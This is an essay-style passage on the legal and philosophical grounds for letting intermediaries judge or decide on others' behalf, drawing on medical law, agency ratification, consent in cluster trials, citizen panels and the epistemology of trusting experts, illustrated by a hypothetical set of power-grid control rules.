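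A federal court in Maine traced the doctrine to the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1967). The idea is probably a little older, since another federal appeals court, soon after *Sterling*, also cited a 1963 California case for it.

The doctor may explain, vouch or decide. Some doctors explain the side effects and let the patient choose, while others recommend a pill and the patient takes it on trust. Judges in the 1960s also accepted that a doctor could decide for the patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit wrote that a person may take a risky new drug by his own informed choice or by "a choice made on his behalf by his physician." The drug maker's duty is the same in each case, so the doctrine protects patients only if the doctor does one of these jobs.

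In *Davis*, no doctor weighed the vaccine's risks for the individual patient. Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old in the lumber business, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass vaccination clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in March 1963. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralyzed from the waist down. Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had announced that this type of vaccine carried a risk of less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults. The Surgeon General's advisers recommended giving it only to children in mass campaigns, though they still recommended it for adults at high risk.

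Wyeth's salesman told the local medical society about the announcement, and the society decided to include adults anyway. West Yellowstone had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Each bottle of 100 doses came with a leaflet describing the risk, but the pharmacist didn't read it. The posters didn't mention the risk, and Davis came away thinking it was his civic duty to take part.

The court gave two main reasons why warning the doctor is ordinarily enough. The choice is essentially a medical one, which the doctor makes in light of the patient's needs, and manufacturers have difficulty reaching patients directly. The first reason did not apply in West Yellowstone, because no doctor had weighed the risk for Davis or anyone else in line. The court held that Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine, and ordered a new trial.

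Wyeth argued that any sensible person would have accepted a risk of less than one in a million. But officials had forecast that only about 0.9 adults per million would catch paralytic polio naturally in 1962, so Davis's risk was roughly the same with or without the vaccine. A doctor might still have recommended it, since Davis had young children and later official advice said parents in particular should consider it. The court reasoned that the choice could reasonably have gone either way, and that nobody had considered Davis's own circumstances in making it.

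The medical society was expert and well informed, and it had no obvious bad motive. It may have been right that vaccinating adults was good for eastern Idaho and its neighbors. One judge dissented partly because Wyeth had warned the society, which was in charge of the campaign. But deciding that a program is good for a population is different from deciding that each person in it should take the risk. When an intermediary had decided only the first, the *Davis* court returned the choice to the individual. It suggested that posters, forms or a spoken warning could have been enough, and did not require a doctor at every clinic.

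That remedy is only partly available in the grid case. The safety panel, like the medical society, might conclude that the new rules are good for the region without considering what a blackout would do to someone on a home ventilator. A warning would let that resident buy a backup battery but not refuse the rules. The panel would have to consider ventilator users specifically, which it could do because they are an identifiable group. The court thought a manufacturer's duty to warn was clearest when a danger falls on an identifiable group, such as people with a particular allergy.

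Arnold & Porter's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014) describes another exception, for companies that market directly to consumers. The New Jersey Supreme Court created it in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), allowing women to sue over a contraceptive implant after lower courts had held that the doctrine blocked their claims. Eight years later, *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007), a law review article defending the doctrine, could still point to only this one case for the exception.

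A patient who asks for a drug she saw on television still needs a prescription, so the advertising exception can't rest on a lack of individual judgment. The exception is easier to defend by the *Davis* court's second reason, which is that a company able to advertise to patients can also warn them. A company with a good intermediary must therefore still be honest when it speaks to the principals itself, and the same would be true of the grid company if it advertised its new rules to residents.

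### Approving what an agent has already done

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and company buyers, readily allows something very like the latecomer's "you decide." DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal may consent in advance to everything an agent does on the principal's behalf, without hearing about each deal. DeMott, a law professor, oversaw the drafting of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on the subject.

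The safeguards mostly concern loyalty and control. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act loyally and do only what they reasonably believe the principal wants. The principal can withdraw the agent's authority. An agent can pass the job to someone else only if authorized to do so, and remains responsible for what that person does. An agent with a conflict of interest needs the principal's consent, and normally must disclose all material facts to get it.

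The principal may say that they don't want to know those facts, but their consent must still concern a specific act, or a type of act they could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A homeowner could tell an estate agent that she doesn't want the details of his other clients, but she couldn't agree in advance to every conflict of interest he might have.

The law is stricter about ratification, in which a principal approves an act after an agent has done it without authority. DeMott writes that the principal must be informed of all material facts and must consent to something specific. In one of her examples, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim without permission, cashed the $25,000 check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but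 the court held that his conduct did not clearly amount to ratification.

It makes sense to ask for more information after a decision than before it. When the latecomer says "you decide," nobody knows yet what the dish will be. Once an agent has signed a contract, the principal can ask to see its terms.

Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who didn't know the material facts and was unaware of lacking that knowledge. A principal who knew they were missing facts and ratified anyway can't use that ignorance to avoid the deal. Courts don't always state the rule this way. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification* (2025), requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events."

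*Combs v. Scott*, an 1866 Massachusetts case, shows how hard it can be to apply the distinction. The court held that a principal who had misunderstood material facts was not bound by the ratification, even if a few questions would have cleared up the mistake. It added that a person who deliberately avoided learning the facts would still be bound.

In the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), a firm's advertising writer, Gavin, signed a contract for printed illustrations without authority. When the bills arrived, Gavin told his employer, Froug, that the firm would pay only for the illustrations it used, although the contract covered all of them. The firm used some, paid for those and refused to pay for the rest. The court made it pay, quoting a legal encyclopedia on the principal who "has such confidence in his agent that he is willing to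 assume the risk."

That description doesn't fit Froug very well, because he seems to have thought he knew the terms from Gavin. The better reason for the decision is that Froug knew a contract existed and kept using the illustrations, while the seller had done nothing to mislead him. Someone had to bear the cost of Gavin's error, and it was fairer for that to be the firm that employed him.

The rule in section 4.06 makes more sense as an account of permission. Someone who knows they haven't seen the details can choose to ask for them, refuse, or take the risk, but someone who wrongly thinks they have seen everything important has no reason to do any of these. The UK Biobank volunteers who took a leaflet to mean that insurers would get no data didn't know they were missing anything, so they have a stronger complaint than Wadmann's trial participant, who knew he had hardly read the information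 sheet.

An intermediary should therefore tell principals what it has not checked. If the grid regulator announces that nobody has read the whole analysis and lists the parts its engineers tested, a legislature that lets the rules go ahead knowingly accepts a risk. If the regulator instead publishes a summary that doesn't mention the gaps, the legislature may approve the same rules without realizing there is a risk.

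| Rule | Who understands | Who chooses | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing a partner's debts (UK) | The guarantor, once a solicitor has explained | The guarantor | A private meeting, figures from the bank, a clear statement that she may refuse, and written confirmation to the bank |
| Purchaser representative (US) | The representative, sometimes only together with the buyer or other representatives | The buyer | Competence, independence from the seller, written acknowledgment for each investment, and disclosure of conflicts |
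| Works council assessing AI (Germany) | The council, with an expert's help | The employer after consulting the council, or both jointly for monitoring devices | Timely information and a right to an expert |
| Learned intermediary doctrine (US) | The doctor, and the patient if the doctor explains | The patient or the doctor | An adequate warning to the doctor, or to the patient where no doctor weighs the individual's risk |
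| Authority given to an agent in advance (US) | The agent | The agent | Loyalty, staying within the authority given, and consent to any conflict of interest |
| Ratifying an agent's unauthorized act (US) | The principal, unless they knowingly go ahead without the facts | The principal, after the agent has acted | Knowledge of the material facts, or awareness of not having it |

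## Why expertise alone gives no right to decide for others

The solicitor, the purchaser representative and the works council's expert are useful because they know things their principals don't. But each was also given the job. The wife named her solicitor, the buyer signed an acknowledgment, and the employees elected the council that called in the expert. The second premise requires an intermediary to get the job of judging from the people affected or from a body entitled to act for them.

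If the grid company's engineers make better decisions about electricity than any resident would, it may seem pointless to ask who appointed them. One of the most influential philosophical accounts of authority seems to support this view.

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authorities exist to serve the people under them and should base their decisions on reasons those people already have. According to his *normal justification thesis*, an authority normally has legitimate authority over someone if that person would act better on those reasons by following its instructions than by working things out alone. A sailor new to a coast, for example, wants to keep off the rocks. If she will do that more reliably by obeying the harbor pilot than by reading the water herself, she has good reason to treat the pilot's instructions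 as binding.

Raz added that an instruction should replace the reasons behind it, not be weighed alongside them. Suppose a resident would pick the safer of two grid settings 70% of the time, and an engineer would pick it 90% of the time. If the resident follows the engineer only when they agree, the resident always ends up with their own first choice and is still right only 70% of the time. To do better, the resident has to follow the engineer in at least some cases where the engineer seems wrong.

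On this account, a body can have authority over some people and not others. In Raz's example, a government that regulates drugs may have authority on drug safety over most citizens but not over an expert pharmacologist, who would gain nothing by deferring to it. In later work, Raz also required that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself. Few people, for example, would let a matchmaker choose their spouse, even if the matchmaker had a long record of lasting couples.

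The grid seems to fit the account well. Residents want steady power, and hardly anyone's self-respect depends on choosing when a line disconnects.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepted that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denied that this puts them in charge. He called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy." A person can agree that an expert is right and still ask why the expert should have authority over others.

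Estlund's reason is that nobody may rule others on grounds that some of them could reasonably reject, and any choice of experts will attract reasonable objections. Even if the experts are chosen by a fair test, those who pass may share a bias that nobody has thought to measure. Residents of a poor district might suspect such a bias if the engineers deciding which districts lose electricity first all live in the suburbs. Their worry could be reasonable even if they can't point to an error.

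Raz has a good reply. Everyone in the region shares one grid, so someone has to set one rule for all of them, and only a body that people will follow can do that. A brilliant hobbyist with a better plan can't coordinate them, because they won't follow him. So Raz's account doesn't give authority to every expert, and it explains why the official regulator might have authority when the hobbyist doesn't.

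The reply works less well when people's interests conflict, because Raz's test applies to each person separately. A rule that cuts power to the ventilator user's district first may help everyone else act on their reasons without helping her act on hers. She may have a moral reason to bear a fair share of the risk, but engineering can't determine what share is fair.

Estlund's position also faces a difficulty, because people sometimes seem to come under an authority they never accepted. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger can't escape the duty to obey by saying he never agreed to it. Estlund explained this by arguing that it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse to agree, and that a wrongful refusal has no effect. A defender of expert rule could say the same of residents who refuse to accept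 a competent regulator.

A flight attendant's authority in an emergency rests on more than competence. Everyone on board knows her role, and there is no time to choose someone else. A passenger with better first-aid training would not take over her position just because of that training. New control rules for a power grid are rarely so urgent, so there is usually time to settle who should decide.

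Authority in Raz's sense also differs from authorization. Raz was explaining when people ought to do as they are told, whereas authorization concerns what others may do to them. A patient may be foolish to ignore a surgeon's advice, but the surgeon still can't operate until the patient consents. Raz's account is most useful once an intermediary has been appointed, because it explains why principals shouldn't reopen every decision they dislike, but it doesn't show that skill alone entitles anyone to the role.

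### When a whole village is in the trial

Medical researchers face this problem in *cluster randomized trials*, which randomly assign whole groups of people, such as villages, schools or clinics, to one treatment or another. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial that tried to reduce smoking across entire communities through public education. The researchers could not have assigned neighbors to different groups, because everyone in town would have seen the same campaign.

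Individual consent is often hard to get in trials that assign treatments to whole groups. There may be too many people to ask, and researchers often assign the groups before they know who is in them. Sometimes people can hardly avoid the treatment even if they refuse it, as when it is added to a village's water supply.

In 1999, Edwards and colleagues proposed that researchers turn to someone with the power to "deliver" the group. Such a *gatekeeper*, who might be a mayor, a school principal or a village leader, gives or refuses permission on the group's behalf. In trials where everyone gets the same intervention, the gatekeeper would accept or decline it for all of them. The UK's Medical Research Council took a similar position in 2002, although it conceded that a gatekeeper's permission is not truly equivalent to individual consent.

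Gatekeepers became common, though researchers did not always report using them. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012) drew a random sample of 300 published trials for *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*. Only 69 of the reports clearly identified a gatekeeper, but 95% of the 181 trial researchers who replied to the team's survey said their trial had used one. Coaches agreed to injury-prevention trials for their players. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise program, teachers accepted the program on behalf of their pupils, whether or not the parents had agreed to let researchers assess their children.

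Gallo and colleagues deny that gatekeepers can generally consent on behalf of others. In medicine, when a patient can't decide, someone else consents, usually a close relative who is likely to know the patient's values and care about the patient's welfare. Most members of a village or workplace can decide for themselves, and a mayor doesn't know what each of them values. Gatekeepers therefore lack both of the usual grounds for consenting for someone else.

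They allow one exception, for cases in which the members have "autonomously authorized" the gatekeeper to decide for them, and add that this rarely happens. The exception is the latecomer's "you decide" on a larger scale, and it is hard to meet because each member has to give the authorization. If 80 out of 100 villagers tell their leader to accept or reject trials for them, the leader has permission to decide for those 80 but not for the other 20.

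*The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) turned this view into guidance for researchers and ethics committees. A panel of 19 people, including ethicists, trial researchers and consumer representatives, agreed on its 15 recommendations without recorded dissent. Under Recommendation 8, gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of individuals in their group. Unlike Gallo and colleagues' analysis, the recommendation states no exception for members who have authorized the gatekeeper.

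Under the Ottawa Statement, researchers should still get permission from any gatekeeper with legitimate authority to speak for a group or organization that a trial may substantially affect. They must then ask the individuals for consent, unless an ethics committee has waived it.

Community permission and individual consent are both needed because they protect different things. Gallo and colleagues give the example of research into the genetics of breast cancer among Ashkenazi Jews. Researchers can protect each volunteer by keeping names secret, but if they publish the name of the community, people may come to see all Ashkenazi Jews as prone to the disease and discriminate against them. A volunteer can accept risks to herself, but she can't accept that risk for everyone else in the community. A community leader also can't give up a volunteer's right to refuse a blood test. So a community can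 stop a study by refusing, but its permission only allows researchers to start asking individuals for consent.

The Ottawa Statement, by Weijer and colleagues, sets two conditions for a gatekeeper to speak for a group: the person's role must include making this kind of decision for the group, and the members must recognize that authority. Gallo and colleagues likewise look for widespread satisfaction among those affected with the gatekeeper's power to decide. The two conditions work best together, because a popular village leader's role may not include enrolling people in research, and an official whose role does include it may have lost the group's confidence. Gallo and colleagues also cite evidence that community leaders' views are generally a poor substitute for those of the members.

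They analyze an HIV-prevention trial among women in 18 low-income housing developments in five US cities. The researchers ran workshops for local opinion leaders, who then organized community events to encourage safer behavior. The trial could have stigmatized the residents as a group, but no one had the authority to make a binding decision for them. The housing managers could let researchers use the buildings but could not represent the women who lived there. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the right course was consultation, which the researchers had carried out through focus groups with tenant organizations, health workers and others. Consultation can improve a study, but researchers may reject the advice if they have good reasons.

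Under the Ottawa Statement, an ethics committee may waive consent only if asking individuals is impracticable and the study poses no more than minimal risk. Gallo and colleagues say that if a study needs individual consent but can't get it and doesn't qualify for a waiver, it should not go ahead on a gatekeeper's permission. By that standard, nobody could approve the new grid rules as an experiment, because a blackout could kill someone on a ventilator.

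This strictness may seem odd, because governments routinely impose risks on people. Weijer and colleagues themselves mention taxes and speed limits as decisions that communities legitimately make for their members. A council may raise the speed limit on every road in town without asking each driver, yet it might need every driver's consent to raise it on a randomly chosen half of the roads to study the effect. If the change is equally risky either way, it is hard to see why studying it should require more permission.

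One reason research requires individual consent is that it exposes people to risks partly for the benefit of others, and Gallo and colleagues hold that consent lets participants adopt the study's aims as their own. Another is that voters have not usually elected anyone to enroll them in studies. By contrast, they know that a council sets speed limits, and they can remove councillors who set them badly. This suggests that an elected body can impose some risks without individual consent, provided it was elected to make that kind of decision.

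Insisting on consent can have serious drawbacks. In the Keystone study, which was not randomized, researchers gave staff in 103 US intensive care units a checklist and training to prevent catheter infections. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. After an anonymous complaint, federal officials ruled that the researchers should have obtained consent from staff and patients, and the study was suspended. The researchers were right about infections, but that did not give them permission to study people. It is far from clear, however, that they needed the patients' permission. Under the Ottawa Statement, patients are not research participants merely because someone has trained their doctors to follow good practice, unless researchers also deal with them directly or collect identifiable information about them.

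### When nobody can be asked

A trial of a new treatment for cardiac arrest has to enroll unconscious people who may die within minutes, which leaves no time to find anyone who can speak for them. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed some of these trials to go ahead without consent under 21 CFR 50.24.

The rule applies only to life-threatening conditions for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. It covers patients only if their condition leaves them unable to consent, treatment has to start before researchers can get consent from a legal representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance. The study must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, and there must be no other practicable way to carry it out. An ethics committee has to approve it, with the agreement of a doctor who is not otherwise involved.

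Several other safeguards surround the committee's decision:

- Before the trial starts, someone must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place, and the sponsor must publicly disclose the plans, risks and expected benefits.
- Researchers must try to reach a legal representative in the time available. If they can't, they must try, where feasible, to reach a family member and ask whether that person objects.
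- An independent committee must monitor the data as they come in.
- Researchers must inform the patient, or a representative or relative, as soon as they can, and the patient can leave the study without penalty.
- After the trial, the sponsor must publish enough information for the communities and other researchers to learn what happened.

The doctor supplies independent judgment, the relative may know what the patient would refuse, and the community consultation may reveal objections that the researchers had not considered. Together these make it reasonable to act without the patient's authorization, but they do not amount to it. This is why the rule is called an exception from informed consent and does not treat the community as having consented for the patient.

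In one trial, ambulance crews in several US cities gave PolyHeme, a blood substitute, to badly injured patients who were losing blood. Residents could opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet. But some patients kept receiving PolyHeme after they reached the hospital, where donated blood was available. Several bioethicists argued that this part of the trial broke the rule for research without consent, because blood is a satisfactory treatment. Consulting the community did not fix this, since the safeguards are meant to protect patients who have no good alternative.

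The emergency rule gives no reason to replace residents' permission with independent experts, public meetings and careful monitoring merely because the grid is difficult to understand. Unlike the people that rule covers, the residents are awake. They can't follow the analysis, but they can say what risks they object to, and they can vote.

### A panel chosen by lot

One way to consult the residents is through a *minipublic*, such as a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents hear from experts and advocates, discuss the evidence and reach a conclusion. A panel could spend several weekends on the grid rules, which the whole region could not do. Its members would be better informed than their neighbors and, unlike the engineers, would resemble them.

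The philosopher Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* that a political system would become less democratic if such panels could make binding decisions. Lafont considers two reasons people might give for obeying a panel and thinks they undermine each other.

The first defense of citizen panels is that they make good decisions, because discussion filters out ignorance and bias. But if the quality of decisions is what matters, there is no reason to limit panels to a random sample of citizens. Real experts would often do better, and a panel might improve by adding well-informed foreigners or removing citizens likely to be biased. The argument also counts against elections, in which people vote without any such filter. Lafont concludes that this defense amounts to a more egalitarian version of "blind deference to experts."

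The second reason to trust the panel is that its members are like everyone else, so they reach the conclusion other citizens would have reached if they had taken part. Lafont accepts that members are ordinary people who probably have no hidden agenda. But a good sample of a divided public will also be divided, and someone who would have sided with the panel's minority has no reason to think that the majority speaks for them. Lafont points out that a person who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. Citizens could read the panel's reasons to see whether they agree, but then they would be trusting their own judgment rather than the panel's.

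Discussion also changes people's minds, as it is meant to, so by the end the panel may no longer resemble the public on the issue it was chosen to decide. Lafont warns that its members could become "the ultimate usurpers" because they still look so much like the people they claim to speak for.

Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, give a more favorable account of deference, building on earlier work by MacKenzie and Warren. They note that nobody has time to study more than a few public issues, so people have to trust others on the rest. A panel can then serve as a "trusted information proxy," a source that voters rely on instead of studying an issue themselves.

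On their account, deciding to trust someone is a judgment that people can make well or badly. A voter needs to know whether the panel is competent and whether its interests match the voter's own. Both are easier to assess than the issue itself. Random selection tends to keep out people with an agenda, and the members' weeks of study suggest that they understand the issue. This argument resembles the case for broad consent to biobank research.

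Warren and Gastil's main example is a citizens' assembly in British Columbia, which spent ten months in 2004 reviewing the province's voting system. Over 90% of its members backed a rather complicated alternative. The government put it to a referendum in 2005, and 57.7% voted yes, just short of the 60% required. Surveys found that most voters knew little about the proposed system, but those who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support it. By the time of a second referendum in 2009, the assembly had faded from memory, and only 39% voted yes.

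That fits the idea that voters had relied on the assembly, although four years had passed and other things may have changed their minds. The assembly could only propose a question and the voters still made the decision, so the case is quite different from the binding panels that Lafont mainly criticizes.

Lafont's objection is most convincing when people disagree about values. If the grid panel decides that hospitals should keep power longer than factories, a factory worker who disagrees can't assume she would have come to agree with the majority. The objection is weaker when people share a goal and lack only information. Nearly everyone wants to avoid damaging the transformers, so a resident who trusts the panel on how to do that has not handed over a political choice.

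The *semi-blind deference* proposal tries to distinguish when voters can simply follow a panel from when they should look further. It suits voters without firm opinions, and issues that are technical, deadlocked or likely to tempt politicians to serve themselves. A voter who leans one way and finds that about 70% of the panel agrees can reasonably follow it without looking further. If a similar majority disagrees with her, she should look at its arguments or find another source. If the panel splits 52 to 48, she learns mainly that the issue is contested. A voter with no opinion should usually look further too, but one who mainly wants a decision in the public interest may follow a clear majority almost blindly.

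This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but a voter who checks only when the panel disagrees with her will miss the mistakes they share. On the grid rules, she may not be able to follow the arguments even if she looks for them. She could still ask whether a patients' group or an independent engineer objects.

### When outsiders accept a panel

Surveys suggest that people like these panels more as advisers than as rulers. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Each respondent chose the panel they preferred from each of five imaginary pairs. Nine features of the panels varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

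Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose a panel that combined citizens with politicians, civil servants and interested groups than one made up only of citizens. They also preferred random selection to volunteers, about 500 members to about 20, and a majority of 71% to one of 52%. They were more likely to choose a panel that reached the conclusion they already favored. The results were similar in all three countries, although Ireland has much more experience with such panels.

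The differences are modest, and Goldberg and colleagues stress that these don't show a general rejection of binding panels. Respondents rated citizens' panels at 4.85 out of 7 as a way to involve people in political decisions. Those who had served on one, or who trusted other citizens to make good decisions, were more open to giving panels real power, but even they did not clearly favor it.

*Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) found more doubt among voters in California, Massachusetts and the Portland area of Oregon. Only 25% trusted a panel to make decisions for the wider public, while 39% did not and the rest were unsure. The researchers then told some of the Californians about features meant to inspire confidence, such as random selection, four days of discussion and access to independent experts. None of these raised trust, and telling people that the panel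 had heard from advocates on both sides lowered it slightly.

Yet the panels influenced people. Each had studied a real ballot measure and written a one-page statement about it. In the Portland area, 54% of those who read only the official voter pamphlet supported a housing measure, compared with 36% of those who also read the panel's statement, though each group had only about 70 people. In California, the statement also seemed to move opinion toward the panel's view, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

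If voters had been using the panels as trusted proxies, those with more trust in panels should have moved further. Már and Gastil found no sign of this. The content of the statements may have persuaded readers instead, which would be closer to the influence Lafont wants panels to have. But the results don't clearly support that either, because the statement made people better informed about the measure only in Massachusetts, where it had no detectable effect on how they planned to vote.

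An earlier experiment in Oregon suggests that a good panel may make voters less inclined to defer. In 2010, a panel of 24 voters studied a popular measure to lengthen minimum prison sentences and opposed it 21 to 3. Warren and Gastil report that about two-thirds of survey respondents who had not read the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who had. Readers also became more likely to think they needed further information, but no more certain of their opinions.

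Trust in a panel may also depend on the institutions around it. *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis* (Ballangé, 2025) examines panels that the European Union organized in 2021 and 2022 to discuss its future. Participants valued the discussions but doubted that the EU would act on them. Ballangé concludes that panels can't restore trust when people have lost confidence in the system that sets them up, and suggests using them instead to scrutinize officials and express distrust.

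In the grid case, such a panel could usefully question the engineers, demand an answer about ventilator users and publish its objections, all without claiming to decide for anyone. The surveys give little reason to think that most residents would want it to do more. Even if they did, that wish alone would not give the panel power.

### Where a regulator could get its standing

If the grid regulator has a right to decide for the residents, that right most likely comes from an elected legislature that created the regulator and can overrule it. Estlund's defense of democracy helps explain why this differs from rule by experts. He compared democratic decisions to jury verdicts. People should normally respect a verdict even when it is mistaken, because it comes from a fair procedure that tends to get things right. A vigilante can't claim the same respect, even if he has caught the right man. Competence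 still matters on this view, but it has to belong to a procedure that people could reasonably accept.

Applied here, the Ottawa Statement's two conditions for gatekeepers require that the residents recognize the regulator's authority and that the regulator's role cover the decision. A law that lets the regulator approve control rules would normally be enough. But the legislators who passed that law years ago probably assumed that someone at the company would understand the rules. Approving rules that no engineer has fully read may be a different job from the one they gave the regulator, much as giving insurers access to data was different from the research that many biobank volunteers had in mind.

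The legislature can settle that doubt by deciding openly whether the regulator may approve such rules, and on what conditions. Its members do not have to follow the engineering, but they need to know that nobody will have read the whole analysis. They also have to decide how much risk the regulator may impose on people who, like the ventilator user, stand to lose far more than their neighbors.

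## When a lay person has good reason to trust an expert

A legislature that has a regulator approve control rules still needs some reason to think that the regulator, and the engineers it relies on, will judge the rules well. The third premise is that people who depend on an intermediary have such a reason. It can look impossible for them to have one, since a resident who could tell a sound analysis from an unsound one would hardly need the engineers.

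### Believing on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. He could have gathered the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig, a philosopher, argued that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A patient who has never read any cancer studies may have good reason to think that her doctor has read and understood them. Her reasons are about the doctor rather than the research. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each would have to take a larger share of its knowledge on trust.

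Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind it wanted. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. If it were irrational to rely on other people's reasons, nobody on the team would have been entitled to believe the result.

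Hardwig concluded that a lay person may raise an objection but must let the experts decide whether it is a good one, even if it still seems good to the lay person afterward. Getting a second opinion doesn't end this dependence, because a patient who asks her family doctor about the local cardiologists is relying on the family doctor. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, Onora O'Neill likewise said that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

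Hardwig allowed that a lay person can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. When experts disagree, Hardwig thought lay people should suspend belief if they can. That advice is less helpful to a regulator, because doing nothing leaves the old rules in force.

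The argument also depends on the expertise being real. Hardwig thought even a lesser expert's opinion was better than a lay person's. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes this, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that experts have much the same biases. Hardwig defined experts by their long and systematic inquiry, not by their being right, and expected them to be more accurate only where such inquiry helps. So a resident needs to know both that the engineers have studied grid engineering and that studying it improves people's judgments.

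The regulator would therefore be mistaken to aim simply at being trusted. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim," citing people who put their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. People should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust others, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant respect. O'Neill pointed out in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* that people are often suspicious of the trustworthy, so opinion polls are a poor guide to who is trustworthy.

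### Judging engineers without judging the engineering

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Such evidence gives a novice reason to think that an expert's grounds for a conclusion are good, even though she doesn't have those grounds herself.

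Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, developed criteria for citizens with a high school education and web access to use in judging scientific claims. They should first check whether the person making a claim has the relevant expertise, is honest and answers criticism, and then whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, a subject that thousands of scientists study in public.

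The residents may have much less to go on. Suppose only six engineers understand this kind of control system well. All six trained in the same university department, work for the grid company, and recommend the new rules.

Hearing experts argue can help a listener decide whom to trust, even if the listener can't check the technical claims. If one engineer answers every objection and her opponent leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the listener has some reason to believe the first engineer knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth delivery is weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too.

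Anderson suggests watching for people who repeat a claim after someone has refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a person who rejects evolution says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the person repeats the claim. A listener can see that something is wrong without knowing any biology. But if the person had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener could not have caught the error with this test, because the person would have responded to the refutation.

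With all six engineers on the same side, the residents have no debate to watch. The regulator could create one by paying an outside engineer to attack the rules and publishing the exchange.

Goldman shows that whether six engineers' recommendations are better evidence than one depends on how the engineers reached them. Suppose an engineer approves 90% of good proposals and 5% of harmful ones, so her approval is 18 times as likely if a proposal is good. A resident would calculate what a colleague's approval adds by dividing the chance that he agrees with her approval when the proposal is good by the chance that he does so when it is harmful. If he agrees with 80% of her approvals in either case, the ratio is 1 and his approval adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector."

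The colleague's approval does add evidence if he would sometimes catch a mistake she missed, perhaps because he ran his own tests or looked hard for flaws in hers. If he is as accurate as she is and their errors are unrelated, his approval multiplies the odds by another 18. Six approvals could therefore multiply the odds by 18 or by 34 million, and a resident can't tell which by counting them.

Shared training makes the smaller number more likely, because people who learned the same methods may miss the same problem without discussing it. For this reason, Anderson gives most weight to agreement among researchers with different specialties, methods and evidence, and advises lay people to suspend judgment until such a consensus exists. They could easily find one on climate change. Anderson cites a 2004 survey of research papers, of which 75% accepted or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took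 no position and none rejected it. Lay people have no comparable published literature to consult on one company's control rules.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the examiners themselves accept. Six degrees from one department therefore count for little more than one endorsement. Anderson's ranking of expertise also uses publications, citations and major prizes. These are good evidence that an engineer is respected in the field, but they don't show whether the engineer has spent more than an afternoon on a particular proposal.

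Conflicts of interest are often easier for lay people to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, knowing who paid for a study helps a reader judge how far to rely on it. Knowing that the grid company employs all six engineers gives residents a reason to discount what the engineers say, but it doesn't help them find anyone better to believe.

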